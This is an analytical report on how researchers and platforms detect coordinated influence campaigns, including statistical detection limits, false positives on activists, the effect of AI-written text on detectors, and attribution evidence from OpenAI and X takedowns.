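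Most pairs of interest share several items. The researchers combine the p-values for all of them with a standard formula called Fisher's method, and turn the result into a score:

score = −ln(p) − 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The scores of independent accounts average 0, with a variance of 1, and a pair that shares nothing scores 0. The pair in the example scores 2.0. If it also shared a second link with the same p-value, its score would be 3.1, and a third would bring it to 4.1. A pair with only one shared item can't score more than about 3.6, because 100 random redraws can't give a p-value below 1 in 101, so higher scores require more than one shared item.

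The result depends heavily on how the researchers redraw the times, and they try four null models:

- **Uniform-modality:** an action can move to any time between the first and last action of its type in the data.
- **Uniform-account:** an action can move to any time within the period when its own account was active.
- **Account-activity:** an action keeps its date, but its hour comes from the account's usual habits on that day of the week. Two people who both post at lunchtime don't look suspicious for that reason alone.
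- **Item-virality:** the new time comes from the times at which anybody acted on the same item. People who share a story while it is spreading quickly don't look suspicious for that reason alone.

If hundreds of residents share a local news report within minutes of a county's vote on a data centre, three of the four models would tend to make them look coordinated. Only the item-virality model allows for such a rush. None of the four allows for both people's habits and breaking news, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

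### When a group is too small or too faint to find

The researchers next imagine a table with a row and a column for every account, where each cell holds one pair's score. A coordinated group appears as a block of higher scores hidden in random noise. The paper adapts earlier statistical results on when such a block can be found.

Three quantities matter. The total number of accounts is n, the number in the coordinated group is k, and the signal is the average score among pairs inside the group. A signal of 0 means that the group looks like everyone else. The researchers then distinguish three regimes:

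- Detection is **impossible** if the signal is below the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) ÷ (k − 1)) and √2 × n ÷ k².
- Detection is **easy** if the signal is above the smaller of √n ÷ (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1)).
- Detection is **hard** if the signal is between those two limits.

The formulas are approximations that become more accurate as the numbers grow. "Impossible" here means that for any possible test, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing a real group is at least 0.34.

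With 50 coordinated accounts among 10,000, detection is impossible below a signal of √(2 × ln(200) ÷ 49), or about 0.47, and easy above 100 ÷ 49, or about 2.04. If the researchers' model of the scores is right, half of the pairs in the group would have p-values below about 0.36 at the lower limit and below about 0.12 at the upper one, compared with 0.5 for independent accounts. Detection can be easy even when individual pairs look fairly unremarkable, because the evidence from the group's 1,225 pairs adds up.

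The easy limit is the weakest signal that either of two quick calculations can detect. The first adds up every score in the table and checks whether the total is too high. The second, the spectral method, uses the table's largest eigenvalue to measure the strength of its strongest single pattern. Random noise produces a largest eigenvalue of about 2√n, and a hidden group starts to raise it once the signal multiplied by k − 1 exceeds √n. Here k − 1 is 49 and √n is 100, so the signal must exceed about 2.04.

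A slower method would check every possible group of 50 for a suspiciously high total. That should work in this example once the signal passes about 0.66, but no computer could check all of the roughly 10¹³⁵ groups. Nobody has proved whether any method would work between 0.47 and 0.66. In the rest of the hard range, nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, so for small groups "hard" means only that both quick calculations fail.

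The size of the group makes a big difference. These are the limits for a population of 10,000 accounts:

| Coordinated accounts | Impossible below | Easy above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Above roughly 300 accounts, the two limits practically meet and the hard range disappears. The easy limit also depends on the size of the crowd, and would rise from 2.04 to about 6.5 if the 50 accounts were hidden among 100,000 others. An analyst who can narrow the search to people discussing one county's data centre therefore has a much better chance of finding the coordinated accounts than one who searches everybody who has mentioned AI.

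Combining several kinds of action also helps. If a group coordinates equally strongly in M independent kinds of action, adding the scores divides every limit by the square root of M. With four kinds, the limits for 50 accounts among 10,000 would fall to about 0.23 and 1.02. A group with a signal of 1.5 in each of links, hashtags, reposts and replies would be hard to find from any one of them but easy to find from all four together.

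These results depend on a simplified model, which has one coordinated group whose members all behave alike and treats every pair's score as independent. In reality, the scores of two pairs that share an account are related, and a large campaign may consist of several teams doing different things.

### Results on known operations

Researchers test these methods on 26 operations that Twitter attributed to states or political actors and removed. The data for each operation also include ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, ran 20 methods on all 26.

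The F1 score, a common measure of success, combines the share of an operation's accounts that a method finds with the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation. A perfect method scores 1, and one that finds a quarter of the operation's accounts and flags no others scores 0.4. The best of the 20 methods, which connects accounts that use the same hashtag within five minutes, had a median score of 0.39. That score is inflated because the team scored each clustering method on whichever of its groups best matched the operation, and an analyst who didn't already know which accounts belonged to the operation couldn't have chosen that group.

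No single kind of action revealed coordinated accounts in every operation. Looking for accounts that reposted the same posts over a week had the worst average ranking of all 20 methods and failed on the Iranian operations. Methods that looked for shared links often found nothing, because many of the operations rarely used links.

Iannucci and colleagues' own method combines reposts, hashtags, mentions and links. A shared action counts for less the longer the time between the two accounts' posts and the more accounts that did the same thing. If the time gaps are equal, a hashtag used by three accounts counts 2,500 times as much as one used by 5,001. The method ranked first on a measure of precision that the team designed, but second on the average of all six measures, behind a simpler method that connects accounts if they mention the same user within five minutes of each other.

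Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä used the same 26 operations to find out how often real campaigns fall into the easy range. They examined 199 cases, most of which looked at one operation through one kind of action, while the rest pooled all the kinds. The share of easy cases ranged from 36 to 84 per cent, depending on the null model:

| Null model | Easy cases | Cases with a significantly dense group | Cases where that group matched the operation better than a random choice |
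|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 91% | 64% |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 96% | 72% |
| Account-activity | 54% | 95% | 56% |
| Item-virality | 36% | 92% | 42% |

Every row uses the same operations and posts. The easy share varies because each null model treats a different amount of the timing as evidence. The two uniform models ignore daily routines and breaking news, so ordinary accounts often look coordinated too. The item-virality model has the opposite problem and found no signal in half of the cases. Many links in the data had only two sharers. If each shared the link once, redrawing their times from the same two times can only give the original gap or no gap, so the real gap never looks unusually short.

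A statistically significant cluster is not necessarily a covert campaign, as the table's third column shows. A search program found a group that was denser than chance in more than 90 per cent of cases under every null model, but the group often had little to do with the operation. Under the account-activity model, detection was impossible in 51 cases. The program still found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but that group matched the real operation better than a random choice in only 15. The data evidently contain other tight groups, made up mostly of ordinary accounts.

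The predicted regimes do help show which accounts can be found. In the easy cases, the spectral method had a median F1 score between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on the null model, and typically found about a third of the operation's accounts. In the hard and impossible cases, the median was never above 0.04. Its best median was 0.62, under the uniform-account model, for accounts that reposted the same posts. Under that model, it reached 0.40 over all the single kinds of action, about the same as the best of the 20 earlier methods. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers gave the spectral method the number of accounts to look for.

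Pooling different kinds of action helped less than the theory predicts. The formula assumes that a group coordinates in every kind of action, but the average pair of accounts had a score in only 1.34 of the seven kinds. Different parts of an operation also tended to coordinate in different ways, so adding a weak kind of action to a strong one diluted the stronger signal. Pooling made no operation easy to detect unless it was already easy to detect in at least one kind of action. When the spectral method searched the pooled data, only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts it returned in a typical operation were real members, depending on the null model.

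### Why takedown data may flatter the methods

All of these scores come from campaigns that Twitter had already caught. If Twitter found them because their accounts acted in step, a method that looks for accounts acting in step will do well on them. Campaigns that hid better aren't in the data, so nobody knows how often the methods would miss them.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä found that the crude uniform models detected the operations best, although these models ignore most of the reasons ordinary people post at the same time. Accounts trying to blend in with ordinary users' routines should have been harder to find this way. The researchers suggest that the accounts were not hiding, or that the way the data were collected makes them stand out.

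The second explanation is plausible because the data include an operation account's full history, often covering years, but at most 100 posts from an ordinary account, all from dates when the operation was using the same hashtags. Suppose two accounts each share a link once at a random moment. If their records cover three days, they have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing it within a minute of each other. If their records cover three years, the chance is about 1 in 800,000. Sharing a link within a minute of each other therefore looks far more suspicious for two operation accounts than for two ordinary ones, partly because the data include more of the operation accounts' history.

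Operation accounts are also unusually common in some of these data sets. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) list the number of accounts left after removing inactive ones. One Russian operation had 20 accounts alongside 25,550 ordinary ones, while the joint Egyptian and Emirati operation had 224 alongside 242. Half of the 26 data sets had more than about four operation accounts for every hundred ordinary ones. As with bot detection, a method that does well when operation accounts make up nearly half of the data may flag mostly innocent people on a platform where such accounts are rare.

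Pote and colleagues also tested whether it helps to know which app an account posts from, since a team may run all its accounts through the same software. Adding app data improved detection modestly but consistently. X has since removed this information from the data outsiders can obtain, so only the platform can still use it. The company also no longer provides Twitter's archive of removed accounts. Pote and colleagues examined operations taken down between 2018 and 2021, before chatbots made it easy to write a different message for every account.

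### Activists who post together

Even a perfect detector of coordination would flag many people who have nothing to hide. If forty members of a residents' group pasted the same suggested post and link before work every Monday, they would form a small, dense group with strong connections, and the detector would correctly flag them as coordinated.

The methods can't tell an open group from a covert one, because they use only what accounts did and when. Mannocci and colleagues point out that people coordinate in activism, boycotts and protests as well as in disinformation campaigns. Iannucci and colleagues say that, with their method, a human analyst has to separate malicious groups from grass-roots ones. Cinelli and colleagues report that some researchers have avoided the problem by treating any exceptional level of coordination as malicious, a definition that would include the residents' group.

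Schoch and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that real movements spread messages in a cascade, as people see their friends' posts and adapt them, while a covert campaign's workers all follow the same instructions at once. They tested this on #allesindenArm, a 2021 German campaign for COVID-19 vaccination. Its participants were no more likely than random users to post in sync, even though some had openly coordinated.

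The test was easy, however, because people who joined #allesindenArm wrote personal messages, so they had little reason to repeat one another exactly. But many advocacy groups give their supporters a text to copy, as the organisers did in the British consultation on copyright. An open campaign of this kind can therefore look more suspicious than a covert one that varies its wording.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard method to the heated public argument over the war in Gaza. The researchers started with 4.5 million tweets from 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from the last three months of 2023. They compared accounts by the users they reposted and by the hashtags, links, words and images they posted, and kept only the strongest connections, about 1 in 100,000. That left 11 groups of six or more accounts, 541 accounts in total. All the remaining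 connections came from reposts or similar text.

Some of the groups looked like influence operations. The largest mainly reposted accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader and was the main amplifier of misleading claims about an explosion at a Gaza hospital. But most of the groups were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. One consisted largely of accounts that reposted the press office and publications of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community. In another, every account had pasted the same request for satellite internet in Gaza. The researchers found 12 misleading posts among the 191 that the groups reposted most, and these came from only three groups.

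Elmas and colleagues conclude that a platform that treated coordination as a sign of harm would misjudge most of the groups and might suppress legitimate collective action. They tried to separate the groups by asking whether the messages linked openly to a known organisation and whether the accounts being promoted also had a wider audience. These questions are sensible, but the answers can be incomplete. One group had copied a message urging lawmakers to press for restraint, with a link to a ceasefire campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation. The organisation had launched and promoted the campaign openly under its own name. But the accounts that pasted the message reposted heavily and had written almost nothing else themselves, and the researchers suspected that bots might be involved. They could not confirm this from the posts, so it is unclear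 whether the accounts belonged to the campaign's supporters.

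## What AI-written text does to the signals

Copied text has been a good clue to covert campaigns because writing a separate message for every fake account used to take time. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write many versions of one argument, so campaigns are less likely to contain matching text. The operators whom OpenAI banned were already using a language model to write posts. Many ordinary people also draft their letters and posts with the same few assistants, which makes sincere messages more alike. Matching text is therefore weaker evidence of a covert campaign than it used to be.

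Both changes shrink the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 40 in 100 covert campaigns used to post closely matching messages, compared with 2 in 100 independent surges. The ratio is 20, which raises a 5 per cent prior to 51 per cent. If campaigns start rewording their posts and only 10 in 100 still match, the ratio is 5 and the result is 21 per cent. If assistants also raise the figure for independent surges to 8 in 100, the ratio drops to 1.25 and the result is only 6 per cent. Finding no matching text is also weaker evidence against a campaign, since it now cuts the odds by about 2 per cent instead of 39 per cent.

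### Planting artificial campaigns in real data

To measure how well detectors cope with reworded messages, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) therefore created their own campaigns in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram had posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. A Telegram channel is a one-way feed whose posts other channels can forward. The researchers added artificial channels to their copy of the data and posted nothing on Telegram.

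Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, in the style of a real channel and in response to that day's real headlines. Each channel also published separate posts carrying the campaign's message, usually four a day. All the messages were fictional. Some named invented organisations, such as a relief group supposedly diverting aid convoys, and others were vague rumours. The researchers varied the wording, language, timing and links to make 20 kinds of campaign, and generated each kind three times.

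They then ran five detectors, which looked for identical text, shared links, simultaneous posting, similar words and similar meaning. The detectors that compare posts measure the connection between two channels like this:

strength = matching posts ÷ √(posts by the first channel × posts by the second)

Twenty matches between two channels give a connection strength of 0.2 if each channel has 100 posts, but only 0.01 if each has 2,000. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest connections. Without the division by post count, large news channels that covered the same events scored higher than the campaigns.

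The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The campaigns shown had ten channels and shared no links.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
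| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted at different times | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a vague message once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Same, with each channel using its own voice | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each of the first three detectors caught only the behavior it was designed to detect. The link detector was perfect when a campaign shared links and useless otherwise. Looking for similar words worked fairly well on reworded messages, but its AUC fell to 0.63 when a campaign had only five channels.

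The semantic similarity detector did much better. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and checks how close the lists are. It works across languages, so it could match an English post with a Russian version of the same claim. It found every campaign that posted its message four times a day, including the vague ones. When the researchers selected as many top-scoring channels as the campaign contained, at least 87 per cent of them belonged to it.

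The detector failed on campaigns that posted a vague message once a day. Its AUC was high, at 0.94, but on average only one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. When each channel also wrote in its own voice, the figure fell to about one in 30. Picking channels at random would have done about as well, since roughly one in 20 belonged to the campaign. The real channels that relayed the same news agencies were more alike than the fake ones.

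An account's behaviour may remain a useful sign of coordinated influence for longer than its text. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) distinguished 99 Russian troll accounts from ordinary Reddit users with a score of 94.9 per cent using only their activity patterns, compared with 91.2 per cent using their text. However, those accounts were active before modern chatbots existed.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

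An analyst who wants to catch the quiet campaigns has to lower the threshold for suspicion. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set it low enough to catch 80 per cent of each campaign's channels. The semantic detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of real channels for campaigns that posted four times a day, but 16.6 per cent for the quiet campaign whose channels each used their own voice. With ten campaign channels among 195 real ones, that means flagging about 32 real channels along with eight from the campaign.

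The errors varied by political perspective and by detector. The semantic detector flagged 30 per cent of the channels the researchers labelled "alternative geopolitics", 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran and 16 per cent of the pro-Russian ones. It flagged 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the war, the detector for similar words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 8 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

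These groups are small, so the percentages are rough. A plausible cause of the pattern is that both detectors penalise communities whose members rely on the same sources. The channels that collect and repost open-source intelligence had high error rates with both detectors, at 29 and 56 per cent. Local Facebook groups that all discuss one newspaper's report on a data centre could have the same problem, although nobody seems to have tested this.

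### Why the simulation misled

TeleTwin, the second part of the study, is a simulated version of Telegram in which a language model played 100 of the real channels. The researchers replayed real posts from official and state media for the simulated channels to read and respond to. They intended this as a harder test, because the campaign's channels could now interact with the others.

Nobody told the simulated channels that a war had begun, yet their daily volume of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real volume, compared with 0.64 for the best simple statistical model. But their surge on the first day was far too small, at 2.2 times the previous week's level versus 10.6 times in reality.

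Every detector failed in the simulation. The semantic detector had found the reworded campaigns perfectly in the real data, but here its AUC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in another. To catch 80 per cent of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the 120 other channels.

The detector failed in the simulation partly because the campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, which diluted their message. The main reason was that one model wrote for all the simulated channels in response to the same headlines, so even channels outside the campaign produced near-identical posts. Their typical semantic score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the same channels in real life. Someone who tested the detector only in the simulation would have concluded that it never works.

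Antonakaki and Ioannidis take this as a warning that campaigns will be harder to spot as more real people write with language models. The worry is reasonable, but the simulation exaggerates it, because real people use different assistants or none, and they remember more than the last six hours of posts.

### Narrative laundering

In some runs, the researchers had five ordinary simulated channels follow each campaign channel. The ordinary channels hardly ever forwarded the campaign's posts, but they did restate its claims in their own words, which the researchers call narrative laundering. In two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 ordinary channels published 46 such posts in the first and 31 in the second, while forwarding the originals between two and five times. When nobody followed the campaign, no ordinary channel restated its message. Counting forwards would therefore have missed most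 of the campaign's spread to ordinary channels.

A person who repeats a campaign's claim because she believes it is still organic by the definition used here. A resident might read a claim about water use from a fake account, believe it and repeat it at a county hearing without anyone directing or paying her. Her words would resemble the campaign's because the campaign was her source, but a detector that flagged her as a member would be wrong.

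The researchers conclude that the channels a campaign influences are among the most likely to be mistaken for part of it. Their figures support this only weakly. In each of the two runs, the semantic detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had restated the message, but also about half of the other ordinary channels. The simulation also doesn't show how often real channels restate a campaign's message. The researchers suggest looking at an account's history and the direction of influence, because similar content can't distinguish a campaign from the people it has persuaded.

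### Sincere writers who use the same assistant

The best evidence that assistants make real people's political writing more alike comes from petitions. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares changes in petitions in those three countries with changes in Australia over the same weeks. Petitions had followed similar trends in all four countries before the tool was introduced, so the researchers attribute the difference to the tool.

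Access to the tool raised the average similarity between two petitions from the same country and week by 0.056, or 23 per cent, from a starting level of 0.240. The researchers estimate that AI generated more than half of the petitions written with access. The typical petition grew by about half, from 110 words. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles, which had favoured "stop" and "let". The number of people writing petitions didn't change.

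An analyst who compared these petitions with ones from 2022 might have mistaken the jump in similarity for a coordinated campaign. Her null model has to come from ordinary people writing in the same period with the same tools. The 23 per cent figure can't simply be carried over to other settings, because everyone on Change.org used one tool with one set of hidden instructions. It is also an average across petitions on every subject, so it doesn't show how similar two petitions against the same data centre would be.

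Using different companies' assistants may not make people's arguments much more varied. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave five companies' models 195 questions that the New York Times had once put to invited writers. The main argument was one that nobody else in the debate had made in 65.3 per cent of the human essays and 3.4 per cent of the models' essays. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility, while two of the nine human writers said something similar.

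The newspaper presumably invited people who disagreed, so ordinary letter writers would probably repeat each other more than these essayists did. The models also repeated themselves less when Kim and colleagues asked them for a varied set of essays, with between 45 and 82 per cent of their main arguments unique, depending on the model. But most people who want help with one letter have no reason to ask for a varied set.

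These essays had no human author. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most research of this kind compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, although many people who use AI do some of the writing themselves. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on assisted writing, including a study by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, found that people who wrote essays with two specialised assistants kept a wider range of ideas than people who used one general assistant.

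Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who relied on it may have cared less about the question to begin with.

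Their second test avoids that problem. They took essays on self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three models revise the drafts using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions. All three models made large changes that moved the essays in the same direction, even when told to make only minimal corrections. A resident who writes her own letter and asks an assistant to tidy it could therefore end up sounding more like her neighbours.

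AI-written text converges in style as well as content. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports a rapid rise in the use of em dashes in congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025, but cautions that this doesn't show that any particular release is fake. Offices with similar punctuation may only be using the same software.

The main difficulty is that assistants seem to make texts more similar in meaning, and the best detector in the Telegram study relied on that similarity. In a survey experiment, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and AI-generated answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The AI-generated answers shared slightly more words with one another than the human ones did (an overlap score of 0.125 compared with 0.099), and the gap in similarity of meaning was wider (0.535 compared with 0.347). Comparing meaning instead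 of words helps to catch reworded campaigns, but it may also flag more sincere people who used an assistant.

### The letters-to-legislators experiment

Throughout 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators. Students wrote some of them, arguing from the left or the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest using the students' letters as examples. A program alternated between the two kinds, and the researchers counted the replies.

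Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the human-written emails and 15.4 per cent of the AI-written ones, according to Cornell's March 2023 account of the study, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The difference was statistically significant but small. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for AI-written emails was about 4 points lower.

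Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the office found the message credible, which is a loose measure because an office may politely answer a letter it doubts. Students composed the human-written emails for the experiment, so neither set came from real constituents. The study therefore shows that a language model could ghostwrite letters almost as well as a person, but not how well legislators can tell genuine constituents from impostors.

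No direct replication of the experiment seems to have appeared. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a project that builds on it by asking how generative AI changes political attitudes and behaviour more broadly. Reply rates for today's models are unknown, but GPT-3 made mistakes that its successors are much less likely to make, such as introducing the author of one email as Rebecca Johnson, a single father.

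Some legislators told the researchers that they spotted fakes by the absence of local detail, and a few represented districts so small that they could check the name. The absence of local detail is a less reliable sign now than it was in 2020 because AI assistants also remove it from sincere letters. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models often cut anecdotes and examples when they revised students' essays, and Corpus and colleagues found that petition titles became less specific once the AI tool was available. An office that ignores letters without local detail would now ignore some real constituents who used an assistant to improve their writing.

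## Evidence from inside a covert campaign, and whether it mattered

An operator who rewords every post can get past software that looks for matching text, but someone on the team still has to log in, ask an AI model for the text and report the work to a manager or client. These steps leave records, usually on the servers of a platform or an AI company. The records are often the best evidence of who ran a campaign, but outsiders can rarely check them.

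### What operators leave behind

DiResta explains that platforms can see the internet address and device behind each login, the pattern of logins, and the connections between accounts. A platform might find that fifty accounts with American names share three phones. It also knows when each account opened, and fifty accounts registered in one week look different from fifty neighbours who joined over ten years.

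A post on X shows only the finished text, but AI companies can see the prompt behind it, including which language the writer used, whom they wanted to impersonate and what they told the model to leave out. Operators also upload reports for chatbots to edit, and these can reveal the team's aims and methods.

These records can mislead too. A VPN can hide a user's location by routing the connection through another country. Staff at an ordinary marketing agency may share devices. A contractor reporting to a client has a reason to exaggerate, so a work report is better evidence of what a team intended than of what it achieved.

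Outsiders depend on clues that operators accidentally leave in public. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the network-analysis firm Graphika found three sets of X accounts linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence campaign. Graphika's *The #Americans* reports that posts in all three sets contained full-width punctuation, the wide commas and brackets that appear when someone types English on a Chinese-language keyboard. Some accounts abruptly changed subject. One covered Philippine culture, fell silent from 2022 to 2024, and later posted both for and against Donald Trump. Most of the engagement came from other accounts in the same network.

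A full-width comma is good evidence of a Chinese keyboard, but millions of people outside China use those keyboards. Graphika also could not tell whether the operators had hijacked the Philippine account, which had more than 200,000 followers, or whether its owner had sold it (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*).

Sometimes the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether a network exists. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Graphika analysts Sadek and Turner (2026) describe more than 300 accounts and channels that published commentary by AI-generated pundits or fake versions of real ones. Many used the same characters and video templates, and pro-China remarks recurred. The analysts could not identify the operators or confirm that the accounts were connected. One character appeared on 154 channels, often talking about gold, silver and investment, which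 suggests that some operators wanted advertising money.

### How investigators grade the evidence

A widely used scheme comes from a 2022 report by James Pamment and Victoria Smith for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats. They sort evidence into three kinds:

- **Technical:** traces left by computers and networks, such as internet addresses, devices and website registrations.
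- **Behavioural:** how the operators work, including their posting hours, invented personas and reuse of earlier material.
- **Contextual:** what the messages argue, when they appear and whose interests they serve.

Contextual evidence is usually the weakest, because many people can want the same outcome. The Chinese government would benefit if Americans built fewer data centres, but so would a resident who doesn't want one next door. Pamment and Smith also separate evidence that anyone can examine from evidence held by companies or governments. They ask investigators to consider the legal and ethical consequences of naming a culprit.

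The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic arm, grades channels by how close they are to a state. Its 2025 scheme starts with official channels, followed by state-controlled outlets and then state-linked channels, whose ties are hidden but established. The last category is state-aligned channels, which behave like part of a state's campaign although investigators can't prove a tie.

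Investigators also have to say how sure they are, and American intelligence agencies use two scales to do so. One gives the probability that a claim is true, and their analytic standards define "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent. The other rates confidence in the evidence as high, moderate or low. An analyst can therefore judge that a government is likely to be responsible but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one doubtful source. Companies seldom separate the two. OpenAI's June report uses "likely" throughout without giving a number, so readers can't tell whether it means 60 per cent or 95.

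### OpenAI's two clusters

OpenAI's 10 June 2026 report covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts. The operators of the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked for comic strips about electricity prices and insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying.

Users in the first cluster wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and repeatedly asked for replies in both English and Chinese. They connected through VPNs, which people in China need because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. Neither fact proves much alone, since a Chinese student in the US might write the same kind of prompts, and many people might use VPNs for privacy. OpenAI may have further technical evidence, but it published none.

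The operators' work reports, which they had ChatGPT draft and polish, are more revealing. They described their aims as building credible, lasting accounts and anticipating how platforms would act against them. One report on Facebook recommended personas with convincing daily lives, backup accounts, interaction between the team's own accounts to make support look organic, and a mix of ordinary posts and paid advertising. It also advised keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Users in the cluster also asked for code to automate logins.

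Reports like these are strong evidence of an organised and deceptive team, because a hobbyist has little reason to write them. They are weaker evidence for OpenAI's further judgement that the operators worked for a contractor to provincial governments. OpenAI didn't name the contractor or the provinces, or explain how it had identified them.

The same users planned to pose as Chinese immigrants, students, mothers and investors living in the United States and message a YouTuber, urging him to get a former Chinese police officer now in America to talk about the failures of US policy. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. The plan shows that covert operators may try to steer a real person's output instead of posting their own, which would leave very little for an outside detector to find.

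OpenAI called the second cluster "Tech and Tariffs". Its users mostly asked for short comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate world technology, and specified that the cartoons should show Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One cartoon, described in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), shows Trump swinging a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" at a wall. These users also wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs. They requested risk assessments of protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai, in terms that OpenAI associates with China's police system. One user called the accounts he ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood websites with coordinated comments.

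OpenAI connected this cluster to accounts on X that, from late 2025, had posted false claims that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company relied on their behaviour. They repeatedly reposted and replied to the cluster's accounts. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post and found that all of them looked fake, with creation dates in late 2025 and few or no followers. This made the overlap stronger evidence than if the post had been popular.

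The link to an earlier operation is much weaker. An X account that posted one of the Trump cartoons had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts from a previous Chinese campaign had shared. Anyone can copy an image, and OpenAI said the overlap was not enough to establish a connection.

| Evidence | Kind | What it supports | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
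| Prompts in Simplified Chinese | Behavioural | The users were probably Chinese speakers | No |
| VPN connections | Technical | The users may have been in China | No |
| Work reports on evading detection | Behavioural | A team was running deceptive accounts | No |
| Police-style vocabulary | Contextual | A possible link to the security services | No |
| Posts and hashtags on X | Behavioural | The operators used the material in public | Partly |
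| Two groups quoting the same post | Behavioural | The groups probably belonged together | Partly |
| Images shared with an earlier campaign | Behavioural | A possible link to that campaign | Partly |

OpenAI could not establish which institution the second group worked for, or why either group had used an American model to attack American AI. It did not say how many accounts it had banned or how many posts it had found. OpenAI needs data centres for its business, and the second group had targeted the company. But OpenAI also published findings that didn't help its case, including that the debate was genuine and that the posts had mostly failed.

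### X's 200 accounts and a check from outside

X's announcement in late August contained far less evidence. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, X said that 200 of the roughly 200,000 accounts in the bot farm were posting "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy. Some posts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and others were AI-generated cartoons of operators getting rich.

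X named no accounts or operators, gave no engagement figures and didn't explain what tied the farm to China. DiResta asked what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, and whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or their posts were just one theme in a much larger spam operation.

TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked part of the finding anyway. One hashtag visible in the screenshots X had published was "capacityauction", which refers to the auctions in which PJM, the electricity grid operator for much of the eastern United States, pays power plants to be available in future years. Few ordinary people would use the hashtag. Linvill searched for it on a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended accounts.

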